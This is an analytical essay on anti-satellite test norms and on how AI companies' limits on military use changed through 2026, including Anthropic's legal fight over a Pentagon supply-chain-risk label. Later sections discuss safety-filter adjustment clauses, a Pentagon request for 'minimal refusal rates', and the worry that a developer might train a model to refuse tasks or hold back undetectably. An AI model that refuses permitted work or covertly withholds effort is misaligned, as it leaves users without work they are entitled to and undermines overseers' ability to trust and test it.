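China's test plainly broke the guidelines that its own space agency had helped to write. The Chinese government said nothing for almost two weeks, then confirmed the test and insisted that it still opposed an arms race in space. The next two governments to destroy satellites, the United States and India, used the guidelines' exception for necessary break-ups at low altitude. American officials said they had to destroy USA-193 because its tank of toxic fuel might survive the fall to Earth, and that they had chosen a low altitude to limit debris. Many foreign observers suspected that the United States also wanted to respond to China's test. India's foreign ministry promised that the debris from its test would decay within weeks, but some of it lasted three years.

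Russia's test came much closer to harming people. The seven astronauts on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their docked spacecraft as the station passed through the cloud of fragments. Russia's defence minister said the debris posed no threat.

Governments therefore both openly breached debris norms, as China did in 2007 and Russia in 2021, and interpreted them generously, as the United States did in 2008 and India in 2019. Debris is harder to explain away than military activity described as peaceful, because radar operators in several countries would have noticed if the American or Indian debris had been as bad as China's. The exception in the guidelines also pushed governments towards less harmful tests. The 2008 and 2019 tests together produced roughly a tenth as many tracked fragments as China's.

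For commercial operators, part of the norm has become law. The guidelines allow a satellite in low orbit to stay up for up to 25 years after its mission ends. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission shortened this to five years for satellites it licenses. The rule does not apply to the Pentagon's satellites.

### The pledge not to test

On 18 April 2022, five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth to their targets without first going into orbit. Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same pledge within six months. By 2024 at least 37 states had joined, including every member of the European Union.

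In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to commit not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, so of the four states that had destroyed a satellite with such a missile, only the United States supported the resolution. Russia and China argued that the resolution did not restrict space weapons themselves. They favoured their own draft treaty, which would ban weapons in orbit but not missiles on the ground.

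The pledge is a political declaration, and a president could withdraw it without asking Congress. As of late 2026, there was no public sign that the United States or any other participant had withdrawn, or that any state had conducted such a test since Russia's.

### Whether the pledge cost anything

Sceptics have a strong case that states gave up something they no longer needed and that, as with the ban on blinding lasers, their armed forces lost very little. The United States had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. It can still practise by firing interceptors at missiles that fall back to Earth or at an empty point in space, and it has other ways to disable satellites, such as jamming. Almost all the other participants had never owned a weapon of this kind. The commitment also covers only tests of missiles launched from the ground, so it does not prohibit using them in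 war or attacking satellites with other satellites.

On the other view, debris made restraint attractive because it harms the state that creates it, and unlike retaliation, this harm doesn't depend on an enemy's decision. States with more satellites at risk therefore have more reason to hold back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test is worth 3 to the state conducting it and does damage of 10 to all satellites together. A state that owns 60 percent of the satellites at risk would lose 6, so it holds back, while one that owns 5 percent would lose 0.5 and goes ahead. SpaceX alone operates more than half of all working satellites, so the United States has more to lose than any other state. This is consistent with its leading role in the pledge and with Russia's willingness to test.

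The visible harm from China's 2007 test did not stop every later test. Russia knew about that harm and still carried out a test that endangered its own cosmonauts. But there is some evidence that the harm changed China's behaviour, even without a pledge. China kept testing similar missiles after the international criticism in 2007, according to American officials, but is not known to have destroyed another satellite. It may have learned all it needed from the first hit. It also has a growing interest in keeping orbits clean because it now has many more satellites of its own, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

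States probably gave up this type of test in particular because its debris was harmful and because giving it up was easy when they kept so many other anti-satellite weapons. Nobody has yet seen the pledge restrain a government that badly wanted to test, so its record since 2022 provides little evidence of its strength.

American missile defence may be a harder case. The Golden Dome programme, which President Trump announced in 2025, includes interceptors based in orbit. Destroying a satellite in a test of one could create as much debris as Russia's test did, but the United States could still say that it had kept its word because the interceptor would not be a direct-ascent missile.

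## How AI companies' limits on military use changed from 2018 to 2026

Google withdrew its pledge to keep AI out of weapons after less than seven years, whereas no country is publicly known to have withdrawn its pledge on anti-satellite tests. OpenAI and Meta had barred military use of their models, but both loosened their rules in 2024. Competition is one possible cause, because a company that turns down military work may lose it to a rival, though it explains some of these changes better than others.

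### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video to help find targets. About 4,000 of them signed a petition and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Management at first defended the work, then decided not to renew the contract, which was worth only a few million dollars.

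Google then published AI principles. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes its promise to stay out of weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. The principles also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The weapons wording left room for argument because injuring people is not the principal purpose of a general-purpose model, although the words "or implementation" might have covered a model that an army used to choose targets.

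Later in 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles.

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had made stricter promises. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said the sale agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018 DeepMind also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

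After Google left Maven, the software company Palantir took it over, much as another supplier replaced Dow in making napalm. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the military has used Maven to select targets in the war with Iran, with support from Anthropic's Claude.

### The pledge goes and a classified agreement follows

Google returned to defence work before it changed its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. On 4 February 2025 it removed the passage that ruled out weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. That phrase refers to competition between countries as well as companies. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon had asked for the change.

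Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out to colleagues that the company had deleted its list of things it would not do. The company kept a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner argues that Google cannot apply this test to classified work because it will not know what the work is.

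In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, citing an unnamed source. The contract describes the system as "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and adds that it "should not be used for" either purpose. According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording shows that such use would be unwelcome but doesn't make it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each decision to fire.

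Under another clause, Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock reads this requirement as a duty to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful.

Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson said the company still supported the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Managers reassured employees that the Pentagon would get only "API access", meaning the Pentagon's software would send requests to Gemini. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's sealed network, so Google never sees the requests. Press descriptions of such networks support this, but Google has not confirmed how the system works.

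### Why 4,000 signatures worked and 600 did not

Just before the deal became public, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work. They included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They mainly argued that Google could not monitor or stop misuse on a network it could not see. By May, the letter had around a thousand signatures.

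Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 by 2026, so the share of staff who signed fell from nearly 5 percent to about half of one percent. The drop probably exaggerates the change in opinion. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the deal, because Google never announced it internally. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs and the prospect that AI would do more of their work had also made staff easier to replace.

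Google's management also had more at stake in 2026 than in 2018. The contract it gave up in 2018 was small. By 2026 Google's models served three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems, and the government had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

Without enough employees to put pressure on Google, Turner tried to persuade Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, whom it would have found very hard to lose. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition to him, and he then joined a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Turner wanted Dean to threaten to resign and infers from the lack of binding terms in the contract that Dean never did. The inference is reasonable but unproven, since Google might have signed the same contract even if Dean had threatened to resign. Dean left in August 2026, and nothing public shows that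 the Pentagon deal was the reason.

The protests did affect how some Pentagon officials saw Google. The New York Times reported in March that they were reluctant to rely on the company because of its refusal in 2018, and that the legal brief had added to their worries. That refusal had made Google a less attractive supplier eight years later, which is the sort of disadvantage the bargaining view predicts.

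Turner resigned in June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on routing power through the electricity grid, resigned in October (Biddle 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Staff in London are about to vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 DeepMind employees. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn 2026) reports that organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. That right would protect individuals who object, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

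### The drone swarm contest

Google did withdraw from one military project in 2026, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones with spoken words such as "left". It had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was pulling out. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

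Google's withdrawal is evidence that competition does not erode every limit. The company withdrew a year after deleting its pledge, when no published rule required it to, and it presumably knew that other entrants would carry on. An internal norm seems to have outlasted the public one, and it affected what Google's own engineers built.

The norm was narrow, however. Google declined to design a system for directing armed drones but two months later agreed to supply a general-purpose model that the Pentagon could use in choosing targets. An ethics review has much less to examine when a customer buys general access and keeps its purposes secret than when a project has a stated purpose. Google also gave up relatively little by declining the drone work, since it lost a chance at prize money but kept its larger relationship with the Pentagon.

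### OpenAI's agreement, phrase by phrase

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said the old wording had ruled out national security work it wanted to do, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The attraction of government work explains the change better than Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" clauses, which came two years later.

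OpenAI reached its classified agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", and most of the limits it then sets depend on other laws and policies.

The ban on independently directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike, so the clause may forbid very little. The clause also doesn't mention target selection, which Google's wording does, though that wording is probably not binding.

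OpenAI relies more on engineering than on this clause. It supplies the model only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. A DeepMind researcher similarly told Nolan that today's large language models are too slow and too big for a drone. The cloud restriction makes weapons that run their own model impractical, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and pass them to weapons over a network.

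On surveillance, the original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology explained that existing law was a weak standard because agencies may lawfully buy huge amounts of data about Americans from brokers. Analysing that data with AI can amount to mass surveillance.

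Customers boycotted ChatGPT, some OpenAI staff protested and at least one senior employee resigned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March the company announced new wording. The contract now forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, a ban the Pentagon understands to cover deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data.

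The new wording addresses Jain's example directly. Its weak point is the word "intentionally", which sets a demanding legal standard that careless or even reckless surveillance might not meet. The Department would also be the best judge of its own intentions, and the wording doesn't protect foreigners. SA Observer reported that Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, called the change a step in the right direction but wanted to see the whole contract.

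OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without "a new agreement". Altman described the requirement as "a follow-on modification", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). These may be the same in practice, but modifying an existing contract sounds much easier than negotiating another one.

### Whether OpenAI's approach protects more than a usage policy

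OpenAI argues that other laboratories weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and then relied on written policies. A supplier cannot enforce a written policy if it cannot see what the customer is doing. OpenAI relies instead on its "full discretion" over the safeguards and on engineers with security clearances. If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

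Anthropic had a stricter usage policy but, unlike SpaceX in Ukraine, could not see how its customer used the product. This is a good argument against relying on a usage policy alone.

Critics reply that controlling the safeguards is useful only if OpenAI may use them to refuse lawful requests. The published text does not cover cases where a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. A classifier may also process only one harmless-looking step in a larger surveillance operation, such as sorting a list of names. Ending the contract would also be frightening for OpenAI after what had happened to Anthropic.

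OpenAI's terms still look stronger than Google's. Bullock thinks they give some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's do not, and he saw no requirement in OpenAI's terms to adjust filters. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the published ones.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

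Some of those other clauses may have become public in September 2026. The records that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They cover the July 2025 agreements, in which the four companies promised prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Only one document, OpenAI's, deals with a deployment on classified networks. Public knowledge of Google's and xAI's classified terms still comes mostly from unnamed sources.

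An updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of P00003 that day. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the released text was an early draft, and that OpenAI rejected the phrase and the Pentagon removed it.

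The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the one with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

The Pentagon's denial was narrower than OpenAI's: its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase was not in any current contract with the company, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). Bliss's statement would still be true, but Evans's would be false, if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and had it removed three weeks later in the agreement it made public. It is also plausible that the officials who released the files made a mistake, and only the signed contract could show which happened.

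Neither denial disputes that the Pentagon proposed the phrase. So the military wanted both looser contract terms and a model that refused fewer requests.

### Meta, xAI and developers outside the United States

Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that originally forbade military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, which it later extended to allies. Days before the exception, reports had appeared that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta objected that this broke its rules, but it could not take the model back. Customers who respected licences, including American ones, had been following the rule while others ignored it.

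xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not known to have had a general ban on military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says that it signed its classified agreement "without apparent restrictions". That early report also missed the advisory wording in Google's contract, so it may have missed something in xAI's. Musk had personally signed the same 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons as DeepMind. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and its Grok model joined the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal in August 2026, together with ChatGPT (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

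The Chinese developer DeepSeek initially had a stricter licence than most American companies, forbidding military use "in any way". In January 2025 it released its R1 model without this ban, under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use. Chinese military buyers soon requested DeepSeek's models in tenders. The licence change may have had nothing to do with the military, since many programmers prefer the MIT licence.

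Helsing, a German company that makes military software and drones, restricts who can buy its products rather than how they are used, and says it sells only to democracies. The Next Web presents such purpose-built products as a way to design the restriction into the technology, which seems too generous because a drone designed to attack needs no further permission to be used as a weapon. A limit on customers is at least easy to check, and it does not conflict with what the company's own government wants.

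| Company | Earlier limit | Terms in late 2026 | Who can change the safeguards | Who can check the use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2018 pledge against weapons and some surveillance | Any lawful government purpose, with advisory wording on two uses | Google, which must help adjust them at the government's request | Probably only the government on classified networks |
| OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" until 2024 | All lawful purposes, with conditions on weapons and surveillance | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI's cleared staff, by its own account |
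| xAI | No general ban known | All lawful uses | Not public | Not public |
| Meta (Llama) | Licence banned military use | Exception for the US and allies | Anyone who downloads the model | Only the user |
| DeepSeek | Early licences banned military use | No limit under the MIT licence | Anyone who downloads the model | Only the user |

### How much of this competition explains

The Pentagon sought several AI suppliers. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single one was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complains that the Pentagon gave virtually no details of the terms. If the companies' decisions were independent and each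 had the 0.8 probability of refusing used earlier, the chance that all eight would refuse would be only about 17 percent.

AI companies faced pressure from their customer as well as from competitors. Hegseth's order of January 2026 gave every AI contractor 180 days to accept an "any lawful use" clause. When one powerful customer makes the same demand of all its suppliers, their terms can converge even if none is trying to undercut the others. The availability of rivals mattered because it made the demand believable, though that availability was partly expected rather than actual. thezvi notes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Claude was still the only model running on classified networks even after OpenAI and xAI had signed.

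The earlier changes fit the competition explanation less well. Google and OpenAI loosened their public rules before the Pentagon threatened anyone, and as far as is known, neither was about to lose a particular contract. They may have feared falling behind in a growing market, which is a weaker and slower kind of competition.

Google's classified agreement is the hardest to explain as the result of undercutting. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory. If the Pentagon did so, Google could have kept control of its safety filters and still had the contract. Turner thinks the Pentagon would have rejected stricter terms from Google and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. But by April the Pentagon had already accepted OpenAI's conditions, and Google apparently agreed to weaker ones. Either the Pentagon hardened its position in the two months since, or Google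 could have pushed harder.

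## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, it knew what the government had done to Anthropic two months earlier. Anthropic had asked to keep two limits in a contract, and President Trump had responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Two courts have since reviewed the government's actions and reached opposite results. One of them, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the history of the dispute, mostly from facts neither side contested.

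### How a trusted supplier came into conflict with the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period Anthropic's terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not treat the bans as a security risk.

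That autumn the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its two bans. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

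One of Anthropic's offers seems to have backfired. Michael later told the court that at a 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but Michael described the offer as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. An officer in the middle of an operation might well have seen it the same way.

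Hegseth issued his order on "any lawful use" clauses on 9 January 2026, in an AI strategy that included the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted the secretary's own order, which probably left Michael less room to compromise.

The argument also became public that month, when Amodei published a long essay calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and newspapers began reporting on the negotiations. This publicity later became central to the California case.

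### The ultimatum and the threat of compulsion

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it.

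He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to them, because some uses were beyond what AI could do safely and others could undermine democratic values.

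Lawfare noted at the time that the administration had apparently dropped its threat of compulsion by the next day. Its reasons are unclear, but compulsion would have had practical drawbacks. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, so it needed a change in the terms more than it needed Anthropic to deliver the model. Officials also could not specify how to train the next Claude the way they had specified the formula for Agent Orange. Blacklisting Anthropic also warned other AI companies what might happen if they refused.

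### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period, so some threat of compulsion remained. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic.

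Agencies with no military role complied within days. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it.

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, on 2 March, in a four-page memo warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to the memo, the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

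Also on 4 March, The Information published a memo Amodei had sent to staff on 27 February. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and said the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Amodei then apologised for the memo's tone, and Anthropic promised to keep providing its models so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat operations.

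### Two laws on supply chain risk

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Congress wrote the older one, Section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require the official who uses them to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

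| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute itself | Required beforehand, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
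| Court that heard the challenge | District court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Department won by two votes to one on 25 September |

### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them in August. The case covered Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February and the designation under Section 3252.

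Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for protected speech, violating the First Amendment. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and of trying to "strong-arm" the military in his announcement, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's statements to the press. The government replied that it would have done the same thing because Anthropic refused the contract term, even if the company had said nothing publicly.

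Lin rejected this for several reasons. Anthropic had imposed similar limits for two years while receiving praise and security clearances, and officials raised the supply chain risk only after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If so, signing by the deadline, which Hegseth had presented as the way to avoid the designation, would not have removed the supposed risk.

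Judge Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". A chance to respond could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, the assumption that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The company had no access to models running on Pentagon systems. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

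Section 3252 did not fit the facts either, according to Lin. Congress had aimed it at covert attacks by hostile actors, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. Hegseth said less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

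Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order went beyond his constitutional powers. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another AI supplier. The ruling therefore protected Anthropic from some kinds of punishment but gave it no right to sell to the military on its own terms.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced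 AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)).

On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two cases. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs for Anthropic. Only one brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

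In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao rejected all of Anthropic's arguments. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. Katsas concluded that this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

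Katsas and Lin interpreted that dispute very differently. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. Nobody at Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The evidence showed uncertainty about how Anthropic might interpret its terms, which falls short of sabotage, though a commander might still worry that the next time Anthropic questioned a use, it would also refuse it.

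The wording of the 2018 Act helped the government. Under the Act, "any person" can pose a risk, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The phrase "otherwise manipulate" is also broad enough that it could cover a developer that openly trains a model to refuse some requests. But because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it could also be read to cover only hostile acts.

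On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also held that promptly notifying Anthropic and letting it contest the decision afterwards was enough. The two courts' free speech rulings are partly compatible because the California case also covered Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contained most of the insults. But the courts disagreed about why officials had acted.

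Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision, whereas Katsas and Rao suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust could justify it (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says her dissent argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. The summary may have left out the word "not", since this argument seems inconsistent with her criticism at the hearing, although a judge could accept that Anthropic met the definition and still dissent over procedure.

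### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings.

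*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and as of 20 November the court had not announced a decision.

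The two rulings give Anthropic a partial victory. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but Lin ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Some contractors may avoid Claude anyway. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

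### What the two limits could stop

Both limits existed only in the contract, so neither gave Anthropic control over a military operation. Claude Gov's monitoring filter gave each prompt a risk score, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the prompts or the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an official disclosure.

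The limits may still have had some effect. Officials and their lawyers often follow contracts even when nobody is checking, and the companies whose platforms carried Claude had also agreed to Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon was determined to remove the wording, which suggests that it took the limits seriously, unless it objected mainly to a supplier setting limits at all.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. Anthropic cannot change a model after that, so Michael's fear is more plausible if it is about a future model, which Anthropic might train to hold back in ways that testers miss. Testers could also miss such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic more because of what the company had said and refused to sign. If courts accept that reasoning, AI companies have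 a reason to keep their objections to themselves.

### What the refusal cost each side

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue in 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

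These losses could have been much larger without the injunction in March. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown by June, but Lin thought this proved little because most of the measures were no longer in force. Anthropic's case therefore shows that a company can survive refusing the Pentagon when a court protects it from the harshest penalties, but it is much less certain how Anthropic would have done without that protection.

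The Pentagon lost Claude, which some of its staff preferred. Scientific American explained that staff would have to remove Claude from one system after another, and that any replacement would first need security reviews. Officials had 180 days from 5 March, until the start of September, to remove it, and the move to other suppliers was still unfinished that month. The Pentagon had alternatives, as Hegseth said, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, but it could not switch to them quickly.

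The government also kept working with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed cooperation with White House officials. News reports cited in the California case said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a Pentagon agency was apparently using Mythos weeks after Hegseth had declared Anthropic's products a risk. A better model seems to have restored some of the company's bargaining power, though not enough to win back its old contract terms.

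### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The dispute is about whether a company may sell its product to the military on condition that the military avoids some lawful uses of it. Even Thayer, who supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to sell to it.

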